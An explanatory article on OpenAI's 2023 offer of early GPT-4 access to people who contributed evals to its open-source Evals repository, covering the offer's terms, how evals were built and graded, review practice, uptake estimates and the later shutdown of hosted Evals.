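# OpenAI Evals in 2023: early GPT-4 access in exchange for contributed evaluations

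## What did OpenAI offer in March 2023?

OpenAI Evals consists of open-source software for testing language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and a public collection of tests. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, the day it launched GPT-4, then its most capable model. Most outside developers could not yet build on GPT-4, but OpenAI offered early access to people whose tests it accepted into the collection.

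Such a test is called an "eval", short for evaluation, and consists of prompts and a rule for grading the answers. Each test item, usually a prompt with its correct answer, is called a sample. ggendro (2023), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, submitted an eval based on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. One of its samples describes eight shapes in words, starting with "a large orange circle rotated at 90 degrees", and asks the model to choose the ninth from a list lettered A to H. The file includes the correct answer, A, with the prompt. The software sends the prompt to the model and checks the reply against that letter. When a good answer could take many forms, a language model can grade the replies, and the test is called a model-graded eval.

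A developer needs the API to run hundreds of samples or to put a model inside a product. The API is a paid interface that lets the developer's own program send requests to a model. A company that wants GPT-4 to sort ten thousand support emails overnight can't do it through ChatGPT, where a user types into a web page and reads the reply.

OpenAI published Evals on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code in project folders called repositories. Anyone could read and copy the Evals repository, openai/evals, but only its maintainers could change it. To contribute a new eval, an outsider added it to a personal copy and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers could merge (accept) or reject. Merged evals went into the registry, the collection of evals stored in the repository. OpenAI put its access offer in the README, a file that GitHub shows on a repository's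 front page and that usually explains the project and how to use it.

### The launch announcement

OpenAI created the Evals repository on 23 January 2023, according to the project index Ecosyste.ms, seven weeks before announcing it publicly on 14 March. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, was mostly about the model itself. It reported, for instance, that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. A short section near the end described Evals.

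OpenAI said it already used the software in-house to find shortcomings in its models and to prevent regressions, where a new version does worse than an old one at some task. It expected customers to have a similar need, since new model versions would "now be coming out regularly" and a product that worked on one might break on the next. It gave the example of Stripe, a payments company that had used Evals alongside human reviewers to measure the accuracy of a GPT-powered documentation tool.

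OpenAI asked the public to supply tests. It hoped Evals would become "a vehicle to share and crowdsource benchmarks", which are standard tests for comparing models, and that these would cover "a maximally wide set of failure modes and difficult tasks". OpenAI already had plenty of broad benchmarks, and the same post reports results on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI asked outsiders more narrowly for examples of things the model got wrong. It supplied a logic-puzzle eval for contributors to use as a pattern, with ten prompts, all of which GPT-4 failed. It also included templates, so contributors could often supply data without writing grading code, and showed how to adapt existing academic tests, using small parts of CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation.

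OpenAI closed the section by inviting everyone to test its models and "submit the most interesting examples". It offered nothing in return. Evals do not come up in the post's separate section on getting the GPT-4 API.

### The terms in the README

The promise stood in the repository. In the README of OpenAI's *Evals*, below the instructions for building an eval, a notice marked with an alarm-light emoji announced that "we will be granting GPT-4 access to those who contribute high quality evals". The offer ran "for a limited time", with no closing date. Nor did OpenAI define "high quality" in the notice, beyond a warning that it would ignore spam and poor submissions. (It set out more detailed criteria in the submission form.)

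OpenAI also limited access to the email address associated with the accepted eval, citing "high volume". A developer who opened a pull request from a personal address could not later move the access to an employer's account.

By submitting an eval, contributors agreed to release their data and grading logic under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse it, including commercially. OpenAI also reserved the right to use the data in "future service improvements" and told contributors that its staff reviewed evals when considering changes to upcoming models.

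News of the offer spread within a day or so. TechBriefly's *You can improve GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* (2023), published on 15 March, mentioned that OpenAI intended to give GPT-4 access to people who supplied "high-quality" benchmarks. Analytics India Magazine presented access as the incentive for the crowdsourcing. A developer in Japan ran the sample test on the morning of 16 March and wrote up the steps in a post called *openai/evalにcontributeしてGPT-4のアクセス権をゲットする*, roughly "Contribute to openai/eval and get access to GPT-4". The developer had heard that getting a good pull request merged brought access, but was not sure it would work.

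OpenAI worded the offer differently in different places. People who joined the GPT-4 API waitlist received an email, which two users posted in the thread *How Long Is GPT4 Wait List?* on the forum of the robotics company Synthiam. Their copies match word for word, so this was evidently a standard message. In it OpenAI told applicants that they could "gain priority access" by contributing evals "that get merged", because "this will help us improve the models for everyone". Metaverse Post's *OpenAI Launches Waitlist for Access to GPT-4 API* reported the same policy at launch in stricter terms, stating that OpenAI would prioritize developers who offered "exceptional" model evaluations.

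Priority is weaker than access. A developer with priority moves up a queue, but the wait still depends on how fast the queue moves and who else has been moved up. In the same email, OpenAI also gave priority to the large group of developers who had already built with its API, whether or not they had ever written an eval. A developer who relied on the README, however, could reasonably expect an accepted eval to lead directly to access.

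A third version of the offer appeared in the form that contributors filled in when they opened a pull request. By 1 June 2023, when ggendro used it, OpenAI was promising access only to "a limited number of contributors" among those whose submissions it accepted. Contributors had to tick a box acknowledging that meeting the requirements guaranteed neither a merge nor access. Read strictly, the form allowed OpenAI to merge an eval without giving its author access, which is hard to reconcile with the README. Most likely, OpenAI wrote the README notice for the first rush and then qualified the offer as submissions accumulated. In the form, OpenAI cited a "high volume of submissions" as a reason why not everyone could have access.

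### Other ways to get GPT-4

The main route to GPT-4 access was the waitlist. OpenAI began inviting some developers on launch day and planned to "scale up gradually to balance capacity with demand", but gave applicants no date. The person who started the Synthiam thread waited without an answer, then signed up again from a company address with what they described as a story about changing the world, and received the standard email in response.

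Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, could use GPT-4 immediately, up to a usage cap that OpenAI would adjust with demand. But this access was only through the ChatGPT website. Metaverse Post noted that subscribers still had to join the waitlist for the API.

The experience of fehzan (2023), who posted on OpenAI's developer forum on 25 March, shows why contributing an eval could look attractive. This developer had joined the waitlist on 14 March, subscribed to Plus, and was already paying to run scripts on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the older model in the API. That put fehzan in the group with priority, but after eleven days fehzan still had no access to GPT-4. Someone replied, pointing to Evals and pasting in the README's offer. Two days later fehzan wrote "Thanks, I am in!", which could have meant that fehzan had API access or was only willing to write evals, and another user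 asked which it was.

Researchers studying the societal impact of AI, or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), could also apply to the Researcher Access Program for what OpenAI called "subsidized access". OpenAI did not give the size of the subsidy in its launch post. Since the program reopened in February 2025, OpenAI has offered successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for twelve months. The program pays for research before it is done, whereas the access offer required contributors to do the work first.

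### Permission to buy

Users with API access still paid for GPT-4 by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI sold two versions of the model, which differed in how much text they could handle at once.

| Version | Maximum text per request | Price per 1,000 prompt tokens | Price per 1,000 tokens of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 ("8K") | 8,192 tokens | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| gpt-4-32k ("32K") | 32,768 tokens, about 50 pages | $0.06 | $0.12 |

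At these prices, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token reply cost six cents on the smaller version. Feeding a document of nearly 50 pages to the larger one cost almost $2, not counting the reply. These amounts were affordable for a hobbyist, if not trivial, but they added up to a serious bill for a company with thousands of users. Early access was valuable to such a company because it could start using the model before its competitors.

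As far as OpenAI's published terms show, accepted contributors got no discount on any of this. At best, they could count on permission to buy access. OpenAI did not mention free credits in the README, the waitlist email or the form. gHacks' *Everyone can aid in the improvement of GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* said that contributors would receive no fees, only access. OpenAI may have given credits to individuals privately, but it did not advertise them.

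Preparing an eval could cost money too. Contributors ran their tests with their own API keys, which identify the account to charge, and OpenAI reminded them in the README to "be aware of the costs".

### The end of the advantage

Early permission to buy GPT-4 access was valuable only while other developers lacked it. On 6 July 2023, 114 days after launch, OpenAI opened the 8K version to every existing API developer with a history of successful payments. ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) confirms the date. OpenAI said "millions" of developers had requested access since March, far more than had contributed evals. It planned to admit new developers by the end of July.

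Existing customers needed to have spent very little to qualify for GPT-4 access. On OpenAI's forum, someone replying to a developer named Paul, who had only recently spent his first dollar on the API, explained that "the $1 offer" covered those with a bill from before 6 July. Everyone else no longer had to join a waitlist but did have to wait for capacity. Some contributors would therefore have got GPT-4 in July anyway, because they had paid for the GPT-3.5-Turbo runs they used to test their evals.

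The earlier an eval was merged, the more early access it could bring. One merged in the last week of March could bring more than three months. ggendro, who submitted on 1 June, could gain at most five weeks, minus any time the pull request waited for review.

OpenAI did not include the 32K version of GPT-4 in the July opening. At some point during the rollout, someone who appears to have been answering for OpenAI told developers in the forum thread *Gpt-4-32k => The model* that this version had no waitlist and that submitting an eval was "the only way to get access". If that was still true after 6 July, contributors who needed to process long documents kept an advantage over ordinary customers, who could not buy access to the 32K version.

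OpenAI left the notice of its offer in the README through at least two revisions. The notice was still there after OpenAI had widened the software to test "any system" built on a language model, and after it had stopped accepting evals with custom code. A later version, otherwise much the same, lacks the notice. OpenAI had then replaced the README's whole opening by 15 December 2023, when EdmundKorley (2023), in *Merge branch 'openai:main' into main*, copied the latest changes into a personal version of the repository. The notice therefore almost certainly disappeared before mid-December.

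The offer still appeared in submissions that OpenAI merged in January 2024. Two of these, evals on Japanese prime ministers and Icelandic grammar, are included in GitHub user Linmj-Judy's copy of the project's history, in *tasks and metrics for Biomedicine from lmj*. Both contain the full text of the submission form, which offers GPT-4 access to a limited number of contributors. The contributors may have filled in the form months earlier, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was still granting access that winter. In the form, OpenAI also tells contributors that "right now, users do not have access" to GPT-4, although it had opened the model to every paying customer half a year before the merges.

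## What did a contributor have to do?

OpenAI wanted contributions from people who did not program. The README's list of common questions included "I am a world-class prompt engineer. I choose not to code", and OpenAI pointed such people to its ready-made grading templates. Contributors still needed an API key and a recent version of Python, and they had to install the software and run it by typing commands. They also had to use GitHub. Daiki Teramoto, the developer in Japan who wrote *openai/evalにcontributeしてGPT-4のアクセス権をゲットする*, could write Python but was unsure of Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, so he did the last steps on GitHub's website.

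### Choosing something GPT-4 got wrong

A contributor first had to find a weakness in the model. In the version of the submission form that ggendro filled in, OpenAI asked for prompts on a single theme, all showing the same kind of failure, such as poor reasoning about the physical world. The task had to be one that a human could do but GPT-4 failed at. Each sample needed a clear right answer or, for some model-graded evals, a full set of marking criteria.

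OpenAI was not entirely consistent about that last point. It ran submissions on GPT-4 before deciding, so a failure by GPT-3.5-Turbo alone was not enough. But further down the form, it asked for tasks that "either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo could not" do, which might have misled someone who skipped the opening paragraphs. OpenAI also wanted the failures to be on tasks the model was "capable" of doing well, and warned that some tasks were beyond language models, but outsiders could only guess which ones.

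OpenAI interpreted "a human can do the task" broadly, as two evals it merged around June 2023 show. Both are preserved in Linmj-Judy's copy of the project's history. One gives the model five lines of Pushkin and asks for the next, which nearly every Russian speaker could supply, according to its contributor. The other lists file locations from Windows computers and asks which looks most malicious. In one sample, the answer is a file called svchost.exe in the main Windows folder. The genuine Windows program of that name is in a subfolder, and malware authors borrow the name as a disguise. A security analyst would probably spot this, but most people would not.

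### Writing samples and choosing a grading rule

The contributor then wrote the samples in a JSON Lines file, a plain text file in which each line holds one item of labeled data. OpenAI required every line to have an "input", the prompt, and its simpler templates also required an "ideal", the right answer. Without its instruction to be concise, a sample from test-match, the practice eval that came with the software, looks like this:

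```
{"input": "The first US president was ", "ideal": "George Washington"}
```

OpenAI preferred that contributors split the input into standing instructions and a user's message, as in a chat, but the software also accepted a single string.

The grading template determined what counted as a right answer. The strictest template, Match, accepts any reply that begins with the ideal answer, though it is often described as an exact match. *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, a guide from the developer-tools company Portkey, reverses this and says the ideal answer must begin with the reply, but Teramoto's log shows otherwise. Asked to complete "OpenAI was founded in 20", GPT-3.5-Turbo replied "15." with a full stop, and the software marked it correct against an ideal answer of "15".

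Match works well when the reply can take only one form. The Pushkin eval includes an instruction to leave out punctuation, presumably because a stray comma could cause a correct line to be marked wrong. ggendro posed some puzzles in two ways, once with lettered options and once asking the model to write out the missing shape. For the first puzzle, the written answer had to be "On an image, a large red triangle rotated at -45 degrees." A model that worked out the pattern but began its reply "A large red triangle" would fail under Match.

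The Includes template is less strict than Match and passes any reply that contains the ideal answer. In its guide to the software, OpenAI (2024) gives the example of asking what year Americans first elected Obama president, with "2008" as the ideal answer. "Obama first won in 2008" passes under Includes, but would fail under Match because it begins with "Obama". Includes also passes "either 2008 or 2012", and it would pass "15" if the ideal answer were "5". A third basic template, FuzzyMatch, also passes a reply that is contained in the ideal answer.

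None of these can test whether a joke is funny. For that, a contributor needed a model-graded eval, which calls a model twice. In OpenAI's example, the first prompt asks for a funny joke. The second includes that joke and asks a model to reason step by step about whether it is funny, then answer yes or no. The joke passes if the second reply ends in "yes". OpenAI also supplied ready-made grading prompts. In one called "fact", a model compares a reply with a reference answer and gives one of five verdicts: the reply agrees with the reference but contains less, agrees but contains more, has the same details, contradicts it, or differs in ways that don't affect the facts.

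Models can grade badly, so OpenAI recommended that contributors of model-graded evals also supply "choice labels", a human's verdict on each of a set of replies. The software could then calculate the share of the model's verdicts that matched the human ones, which should be close to 1. OpenAI's 2024 guide also advises grading with a different model from the one being tested. Portkey recommended avoiding model grading wherever a basic template would do.

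### Registering and running the eval

Next, the contributor registered the eval, which meant writing a short file telling the software where to find the samples and how to grade them. The file is in YAML, a format for settings that people can read easily. For an eval called "presidents", it could look like this:

```
presidents:
  id: presidents.dev.v0
  metrics: [accuracy]
presidents.dev.v0:
  class: evals.elsuite.basic.match:Match
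  args:
    samples_jsonl: presidents/samples.jsonl
```

The "class" line selects the Match template, and the last line gives the location of the samples. "v0" is a version number. OpenAI asked contributors to raise it whenever they changed an eval, so that two people running the same version on the same model would get similar results. Most people could copy an existing file and change the names, as Teramoto recommended.

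The contributor could then run the eval with one command:

```
oaieval gpt-3.5-turbo presidents
```

The software then prints the share of replies it marked correct and saves a detailed log. Teramoto's trial run of test-match, which has three samples, took a few seconds and scored 100%. When he moved on to his own eval, he found that editing the samples did not change the result because the software kept a stored copy of the data. He began deleting the stored copy before every run.

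Some ideas did not fit any template. For example, the natural way to test whether a model can produce valid JSON is to write a small program that tries to read the reply as JSON, and OpenAI's software allowed this. OpenAI's tutorial *custom eval* uses simple arithmetic to show how to write a Python class with one function that tests a single sample and another that runs the whole set and calculates the score. OpenAI at first listed this tutorial among the steps for new contributors, but later put a notice above the tutorial and in the README asking people not to submit evals with custom code for the time being. Contributors could still write their own grading prompts for model-graded evals, since these needed only a YAML file.

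OpenAI would approve only evals that used an existing class. This made submissions easier to review, because staff did not have to check unfamiliar code before running it, but it also narrowed what outsiders could test. Anyone whose eval needed its own checking program could still use it privately, and OpenAI said it "may consider" such evals in future.

### A hundred samples from ChatGPT

Teramoto learned that OpenAI required at least 100 samples only when he read the submission form on 16 March. At first he couldn't believe it, because he thought two or three would be plenty for his theme, but he supposed that a statistical evaluation needed that many and accepted the rule.

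So he asked ChatGPT to write them, requesting 100 natural sentences with one or two line breaks each. He had to tell it to continue about four times to get the full set. His prompt included two examples of the format, one of them a short exchange between Bob and Mike, which ChatGPT followed so closely that every item was dialogue. He then used a short Python script to convert the text to JSON Lines. He saved the file in a folder called generate_json, which suggests that he was testing whether a model could put text with line breaks into valid JSON, where a line break within text has to be written as a code.

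OpenAI had merged only one pull request adding an eval by then, so Teramoto had little to copy when he filled in the form. His submission was number 241, and he did not expect OpenAI to merge it.

A hundred samples produced this way meet the minimum, but they contain much less information than a hundred separate questions because they mostly repeat one test in different words. OpenAI nevertheless recommended the method in its 2024 guide, which uses GPT-4 to generate five questions about a database of cars. All five ask for an average horsepower, and two of them are the same question about cars made in the USA.

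### The 90% threshold

Most contributors could not run GPT-4 through the API to check that it failed their evals. In the OpenAI forum thread *How do I get started doing evals?*, a user named Sal asked how anyone could evaluate the models without access to them. The first reply only pointed to the examples on GitHub and mentioned API costs.

In the form, OpenAI acknowledged the problem. It told contributors to run their evals on GPT-3.5-Turbo and said that OpenAI would test them on GPT-4. If GPT-4 scored above 90%, OpenAI would "likely reject" the eval because the model could already do the task. OpenAI promised to let contributors see their GPT-4 results "soon", but that promise was still in the form in June.

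A low score from GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor guide to how GPT-4 would do. The contributor of the file-location eval measured GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at 18.3% over 93 samples, then tried some by hand with GPT-4 in ChatGPT and estimated that it would get about 80%, adding, "I'll need access to check". The eval looked nearly impossible on the only model available for a proper run, but GPT-4's estimated score was perhaps ten points below the level at which OpenAI would reject it. OpenAI used the word "fail" loosely, since a model could get four-fifths of the answers right and still fail.

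From 10 April 2023, OpenAI required only 15 samples, hoping to make evals easier to create. The change also made the 90% threshold less reliable. GPT-4 had to miss at least two of 15 samples, because 14 out of 15 is 93%, compared with at least ten of 100.

Suppose that GPT-4 would get 95% of all possible questions on some theme right, so that OpenAI ought to reject an eval on it. If each sample is an independent draw from those questions, the chance of GPT-4 missing two or more out of 15 is

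1 − 0.95¹⁵ − 15 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.17.

About one such eval in six would pass the threshold by luck. With 100 samples, about 3% would. Small evals can also be wrongly rejected by chance. If GPT-4's true accuracy is 85%, OpenAI should keep the eval, but on 15 samples the model has a fair chance of missing one or none.

| Samples | Misses needed | Chance of passing when true accuracy is 95% | Chance of rejection when true accuracy is 85% |
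|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 17% | 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 6% |

These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI had discretion on both sides of the threshold and the samples in a real eval are not independent, since OpenAI insisted that they share a theme. In the extreme case, GPT-4 would get either every sample right or every sample wrong, and with 95% accuracy it would fail the eval 5% of the time, whether the eval had 15 samples or 100. Teramoto's hundred dialogues were probably closer to that extreme than to a hundred independent draws, so for an eval like his the old minimum offered less protection than the table suggests.

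Still, the lower minimum favored weak submissions, because a contributor who suspected that GPT-4 could do the task had a better chance of acceptance with 15 samples than with 100. Someone who had found a real weakness in GPT-4 was better off writing more samples than OpenAI required.

### Pull request #1112

After writing and testing the eval, the contributor uploaded it to GitHub, opened a pull request, and completed the form, which included license terms and a request to paste in at least five samples. OpenAI warned that it would automatically close pull requests that did not follow its guidelines.

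In practice, OpenAI's reviewers could be more patient. In early June 2023, hbVLMedia opened pull request #1112, which contained two evals, simple_math and logic_and_probability. The brief justification was that ChatGPT failed a simple problem about cars arriving, a probability question about an elevator, and the "famous ant" problem. hbVLMedia ticked none of the boxes on the form and left OpenAI's placeholder text in place of the samples.

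An OpenAI reviewer with the username usama-openai left the submission open but asked for four changes. The first was to remove unnecessary settings files that hbVLMedia had added for Git LFS, the system OpenAI used to store large data files. The second was to add more samples, because the two evals had three and five and the minimum was 15.

The third concerned fairness to the model. The prompts required an answer with only a number, and at least one said "Provide no explanation", but language models of that time did arithmetic much better when they could write out their working first. usama-openai suggested asking for the reasoning and then the final answer in square brackets. With "[5]" as the ideal answer, the Includes template could match the final answer at the end of a long reply and ignore any unbracketed 5 in the working.

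Contributors needed GPT-4 to fail, and forbidding a model to show its working is an easy way to make it fail. An eval built that way mainly measures the effect of the instruction. Removing the instruction, as requested, made hbVLMedia's evals better tests, but it also made GPT-4 more likely to score above the 90% limit.

Finally, the reviewer objected to ambiguous samples and singled out a problem about an ant. The ant crawls at one centimeter per second along a rubber rope that starts one kilometer long and stretches by a kilometer every second, and the problem asks whether it will ever reach the end. It will, because the stretching carries the ant forward too, and the fraction of the rope behind it never stops growing. But hbVLMedia had told the model to answer only with a number to four decimal places, and gave the ideal answer as "8.9 10^43421". usama-openai pointed out that this doesn't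 answer a yes-or-no question. The number is the journey time in years, but the prompt asks for neither a time nor a unit. A model that solved the problem perfectly and answered in seconds would have been marked wrong, and so would one that put a multiplication sign after 8.9.

hbVLMedia revised the evals, usama-openai approved them, and a colleague merged the pull request on 7 June. All of this took less than a week, to judge by the numbering: GitHub numbers pull requests in order, and ggendro had opened #1078 on 1 June. Other contributors faced a longer wait, and someone answering Sal guessed at a week or two because of the backlog.

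After the merge, usama-openai told hbVLMedia to expect GPT-4 API access "in the next few days". That was about four weeks before OpenAI opened the model to all its paying API customers.

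## How many people took up the offer, and what became of their evals?

OpenAI is not known to have published how many evals it accepted or how many accounts it gave GPT-4 access in return. As a rough estimate from the repository's history, probably a few hundred outsiders had an eval merged, and at most that many got access this way.

### Submissions

The earliest evidence of uptake is Daiki Teramoto's pull request, which was number 241 two days after launch. OpenAI had merged one new eval by then. Teramoto described the open submissions as a mixture of good and bad in *openai/evalにcontributeしてGPT-4のアクセス権をゲットする*.

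Fewer than 240 submissions came before number 241 in those two days, because GitHub uses a single sequence of numbers for pull requests, issues (bug reports and requests) and discussions. Someone asking about an error message also used up a number. OpenAI's staff could also have used some of the numbers between January and the launch, while the repository was still private.

The later numbers also include issues and discussions, so they give only an upper limit on submissions. GitHub issued 837 numbers in the 77 days between Teramoto's and #1078, which ggendro opened on 1 June 2023. Submissions therefore averaged fewer than eleven a day over that period.

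The number of forks also puts an upper limit on how many outsiders submitted something, because they normally had to make a fork, or personal copy, before they could open a pull request. Ecosyste.ms counted 2,697 forks by May 2025. The number of people who submitted something was probably much smaller, since many fork owners presumably wanted only to use the software or look around.

The available direct count of pull requests appears incomplete. As of November 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / evals issue stats* listed 273 pull requests by 165 authors, 108 of them merged, and 58 issues. That is 331 items, but the repository's numbering had passed 1,100 by June 2023, and discussions, which share that numbering, can hardly account for the rest. Nearly half of the listed pull requests dated from the previous twelve months, long after the rush for GPT-4, so the index seems to be missing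 mostly the early ones. Its 40% merge rate is therefore a poor guide to a contributor's chances in spring 2023.

### 447 committers

By May 2025, Ecosyste.ms had counted 669 accepted commits (saved changes to the repository), credited to 447 people. That is an average of about 1.5 each, but a few people made many commits and a large number made only one.

Ecosyste.ms also gives the repository a "development distribution score" of 0.955. A much smaller project shows how to read it. In Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / evhub/pyprover committers*, the busiest committer made 85 of 94 commits and the score is 0.096, which equals 1 − 85/94. The score is therefore the share of commits made by everyone except the busiest committer. For OpenAI's repository, the unrounded score gives

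(1 − 0.955157) × 669 ≈ 30.0 commits by the busiest committer.

The result is a whole number, as it should be if this reading of the score is right. The other 446 committers made the remaining 639 commits. Let *x* be the number who made exactly one. Everyone else made at least two, so

*x* + 2(446 − *x*) ≤ 639, and therefore *x* ≥ 253.

At least 253 of the 447 contributors, or 57%, made a single commit. The true number is probably well above that, because 253 would be right only if all the others except the busiest made exactly two. Some made many more than two. Even Ecosyste.ms's incomplete list of pull requests includes four authors who opened ten or more each.

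This pattern would make sense if people contributed to get GPT-4 access, since one accepted eval was enough to qualify. But plenty of open-source projects with no such offer also have many one-time contributors.

The count of 447 includes OpenAI's own staff, people who fixed bugs in the software, and people who contributed after July 2023, when GPT-4 was already open to paying API customers, so it is not the number of people who earned access. OpenAI merged at least 68 pull requests in the year to November 2024 alone. Some people may also be counted twice, because the pyprover list has one name under two email addresses. The number of commits also differs from the number of evals, since hbVLMedia added two evals in a single pull request and ggendro added a whole family of them.

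Still, 447 is a reasonable upper limit on the number of people who could have earned access with a merged eval. OpenAI said that "millions" of developers had requested the GPT-4 API. If that means at least two million, the committers were at most about 0.02% of them. Such a small share is unsurprising, because joining the waitlist took a few minutes and writing an acceptable eval could take days. But the offer made almost no difference to how most developers got GPT-4.

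### What OpenAI accepted

*Registry Info*, a listing by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, shows part of the registry. It is dated 19 April, almost certainly of 2023, and lists 25 files in alphabetical order, from "aba-mrpc-true-false" to "first-letters". The list stops at F, but nobody chose these files for their subject, so they give a fair idea of the registry's variety.

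Several are puzzles about letters, including anagrams, a Caesar cipher (a code that shifts each letter along the alphabet) and one on replacing characters. Letter puzzles were a natural place to look for failures because language models process text in tokens and do not directly see the letters inside them. Three files concern Belarusian, Brazilian and Bulgarian vocabulary, and look like one idea that contributors copied from language to language. Other evals cover chess, Connect 4, balancing chemical equations, finance, emotional intelligence, which of several people was born first, and converting color codes to a measure of lightness.

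At least two of the 25 were not ordinary contributions. OpenAI supplied "coqa-ex" as an example of how to adapt an academic test, and "custom" appears to belong to OpenAI's tutorial on custom code.

The registry reflects what a few hundred volunteers happened to know and what they noticed GPT-4 getting wrong. It has an eval on Icelandic grammar, for example, because someone who cared about the subject wrote one. OpenAI had asked for roughly this at launch, and the approach produced tests that a company's own staff might never have thought of. But because the topics depended on who contributed, an average score across the registry is not a measure of general ability.

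OpenAI's selection rule creates another problem for comparisons between models. OpenAI turned away evals that GPT-4 could pass, so the registry over-represents GPT-4's weaknesses. A model that was equally good overall but failed at different things would probably score higher than GPT-4 on these evals, because OpenAI had not selected them for that model's failures. Developers of open models who considered using the collection as a ready-made benchmark noticed this bias but still thought the evals useful.

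### Wrong answer keys

In spring 2023, contributors discussed on GitHub how to get an eval merged. One had downloaded the merged pull requests and asked GPT-4 what they had in common, but got little more than a list of broad subjects. Another, who had submitted two evals, was more worried about accuracy. This contributor had spent a long time rechecking every answer and thought an eval with wrong answers would probably do more harm than good.

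OpenAI's 90% threshold made that worry more serious, because a careless contributor could meet it more easily than a careful one. If the answer key is wrong and GPT-4 is right, the software records a failure, which is what OpenAI was looking for. In an eval with the minimum 15 samples, two wrong keys would lower a perfect model's score to 13 out of 15, or 87%, and the eval would qualify.

One submission mentioned in the discussion shows how hard such errors are to spot. It gives the model a line of Tang dynasty poetry and asks for the poet. Five samples were posted, and the answer key is wrong for one of them, the opening of a well-known poem about the Cold Food Festival. The key gives the poet as 韩翊, but his name is 韩翃 (Han Hong), with a different second character. A model that named all five poets correctly would have scored 80%. The participant who posted the samples had asked GPT-4 to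 criticize them against OpenAI's criteria and reported that its response seemed favorable.

OpenAI's reviewers did catch mistakes. In ggendro's Raven's Matrices submission, for example, some settings files pointed to the wrong data, so an eval named after puzzles with a single central shape would have run a different kind of puzzle. The score would have looked normal but measured performance on the wrong task. Another eval referred to an identifier that did not exist. The reviewer, usama-openai, also asked for no more than 2,000 samples, where ggendro had supplied files of 10,000 each.

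usama-openai also asked ggendro to let the model reason before answering, and the two then spent three days on the wording of the prompt. ggendro first told the model to write "the expected output" after the word ANSWER. The reviewer pointed out that a model might write out the missing pattern there, when the software was looking for the letter beside it. ggendro changed "output" to "letter", which the reviewer thought was even more ambiguous, and finally adopted a sentence that usama-openai had written. A colleague merged the pull request on 8 June, a week after ggendro opened it.

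The review was careful, but it mostly concerned the format and the fairness of the prompt. A reviewer can read a prompt and a settings file in a few minutes. Checking 2,000 answers to abstract puzzles takes much longer, and usama-openai did not mention having done so. The number of wrong answers that remain in the registry is unknown.

### The backlog

Contributors also complained that OpenAI was slow to merge evals. Sal, the forum user who wanted GPT-4 for agricultural software, had seen people on GitHub asking whether OpenAI was still accepting evals.

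Someone in the GitHub discussion guessed that the maintainers might have only a small quota of GPT-4 accounts to give away, and so merged a few pull requests at a time regardless of quality. This fits the limit on access in the submission form, but a shortage of reviewers would also have kept merges to a few at a time. Reviews like ggendro's took several rounds of comments, and up to eleven submissions arrived each day.

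Waiting times seem to have fallen after the rush. Ecosyste.ms put the average time to close a pull request at about a month overall, but only six days in the year to November 2024. Both averages come from its incomplete list of pull requests and include rejected ones as well as merged ones.

### Did OpenAI use the evals?

If OpenAI followed its own procedure, it used each submission at least once, by running GPT-4 on it before deciding whether to merge it. It did not always share the results. Neither ggendro nor hbVLMedia received a GPT-4 score in the review, so they learned only that their evals had been good enough.

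OpenAI also said in the README that its staff reviewed the evals, and the statement was still there in May 2025. Outsiders can't easily test this claim because OpenAI did not name any eval that had influenced a model. Reviewing an eval could mean anything from skimming a list of failures to running it on every new version.

OpenAI set up a separate repository, simple-evals, for the scores it published with new models. In the README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI said it was releasing this code to be "transparent about the accuracy numbers" it published, starting with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. So the crowdsourced registry did not become the standard source of OpenAI's published scores. A narrow test of Icelandic grammar, though out of place among headline results, could still help an engineer find a weakness, and OpenAI may have drawn on the registry in the safety reports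 that accompany its models.

Publication also limited how long the evals would be useful. Anyone, including companies collecting training data, could download the samples with their answers. If a later model does well on an eval from 2023, it may have improved at the task, or its training data may have included the answers.

Other people copied the evals. Links beneath hbVLMedia's pull request on GitHub lead to several other repositories containing the same change. One is router-evals, from the organization withmartian, which dates from January 2024 or earlier. Linmj-Judy added the change to another, TablewareBox/evals, in February 2024. These developers copied the whole project, so they may never have run hbVLMedia's math problems.

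### The repository after 2023

In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the repository as last updated on 18 December 2024, with 145 open issues and pull requests. In the README, OpenAI still invited people to submit interesting evals, but it had added a notice at the top that they could now run evals in its dashboard instead.

Public interest in OpenAI's repository lasted longer than its development. By 22 November 2026, the tracking site Star History showed 19,800 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The repository had about 16,000 in May 2025. Star History also showed no updates in the latest week and what appears to be 442 contributors. That is close to the 447 committers of eighteen months earlier, so few new people can have joined since.

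The dashboard product, hosted Evals, worked on the same principle as the GitHub software. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a model sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other", and the eval checks each reply against a human's label. But customers created these evals in their own accounts to test their own products, and did not have to submit them to OpenAI for a public collection or wait for a reviewer.

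OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close hosted Evals, making the service read-only for existing users on 31 October and shutting it down on 30 November. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) recommended Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool that developers can run on their own computers. The company behind Promptfoo had agreed to join OpenAI, and said it would keep maintaining the open-source version and supporting models from other companies.

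The day after the scheduled shutdown, Gonzales (2026) warned developers in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* about tests that silently stop running. Developers can see when a test fails, but if a company's release system skips a missing test, the company may ship a faulty product without noticing.

The shared name caused some confusion. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, cboisen said they could not find the button that was supposed to export an eval in Promptfoo's format. Someone trying to help asked whether cboisen was using the newer platform or "the older openai/evals GitHub framework". Only the newer platform was closing. OpenAI's schedule of shutdowns listed the Evals dashboard, API and graders, but not the GitHub repository, where the contributors' evals were still available to download.

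## Was this unpaid work, and did it lead to jobs in evaluation?

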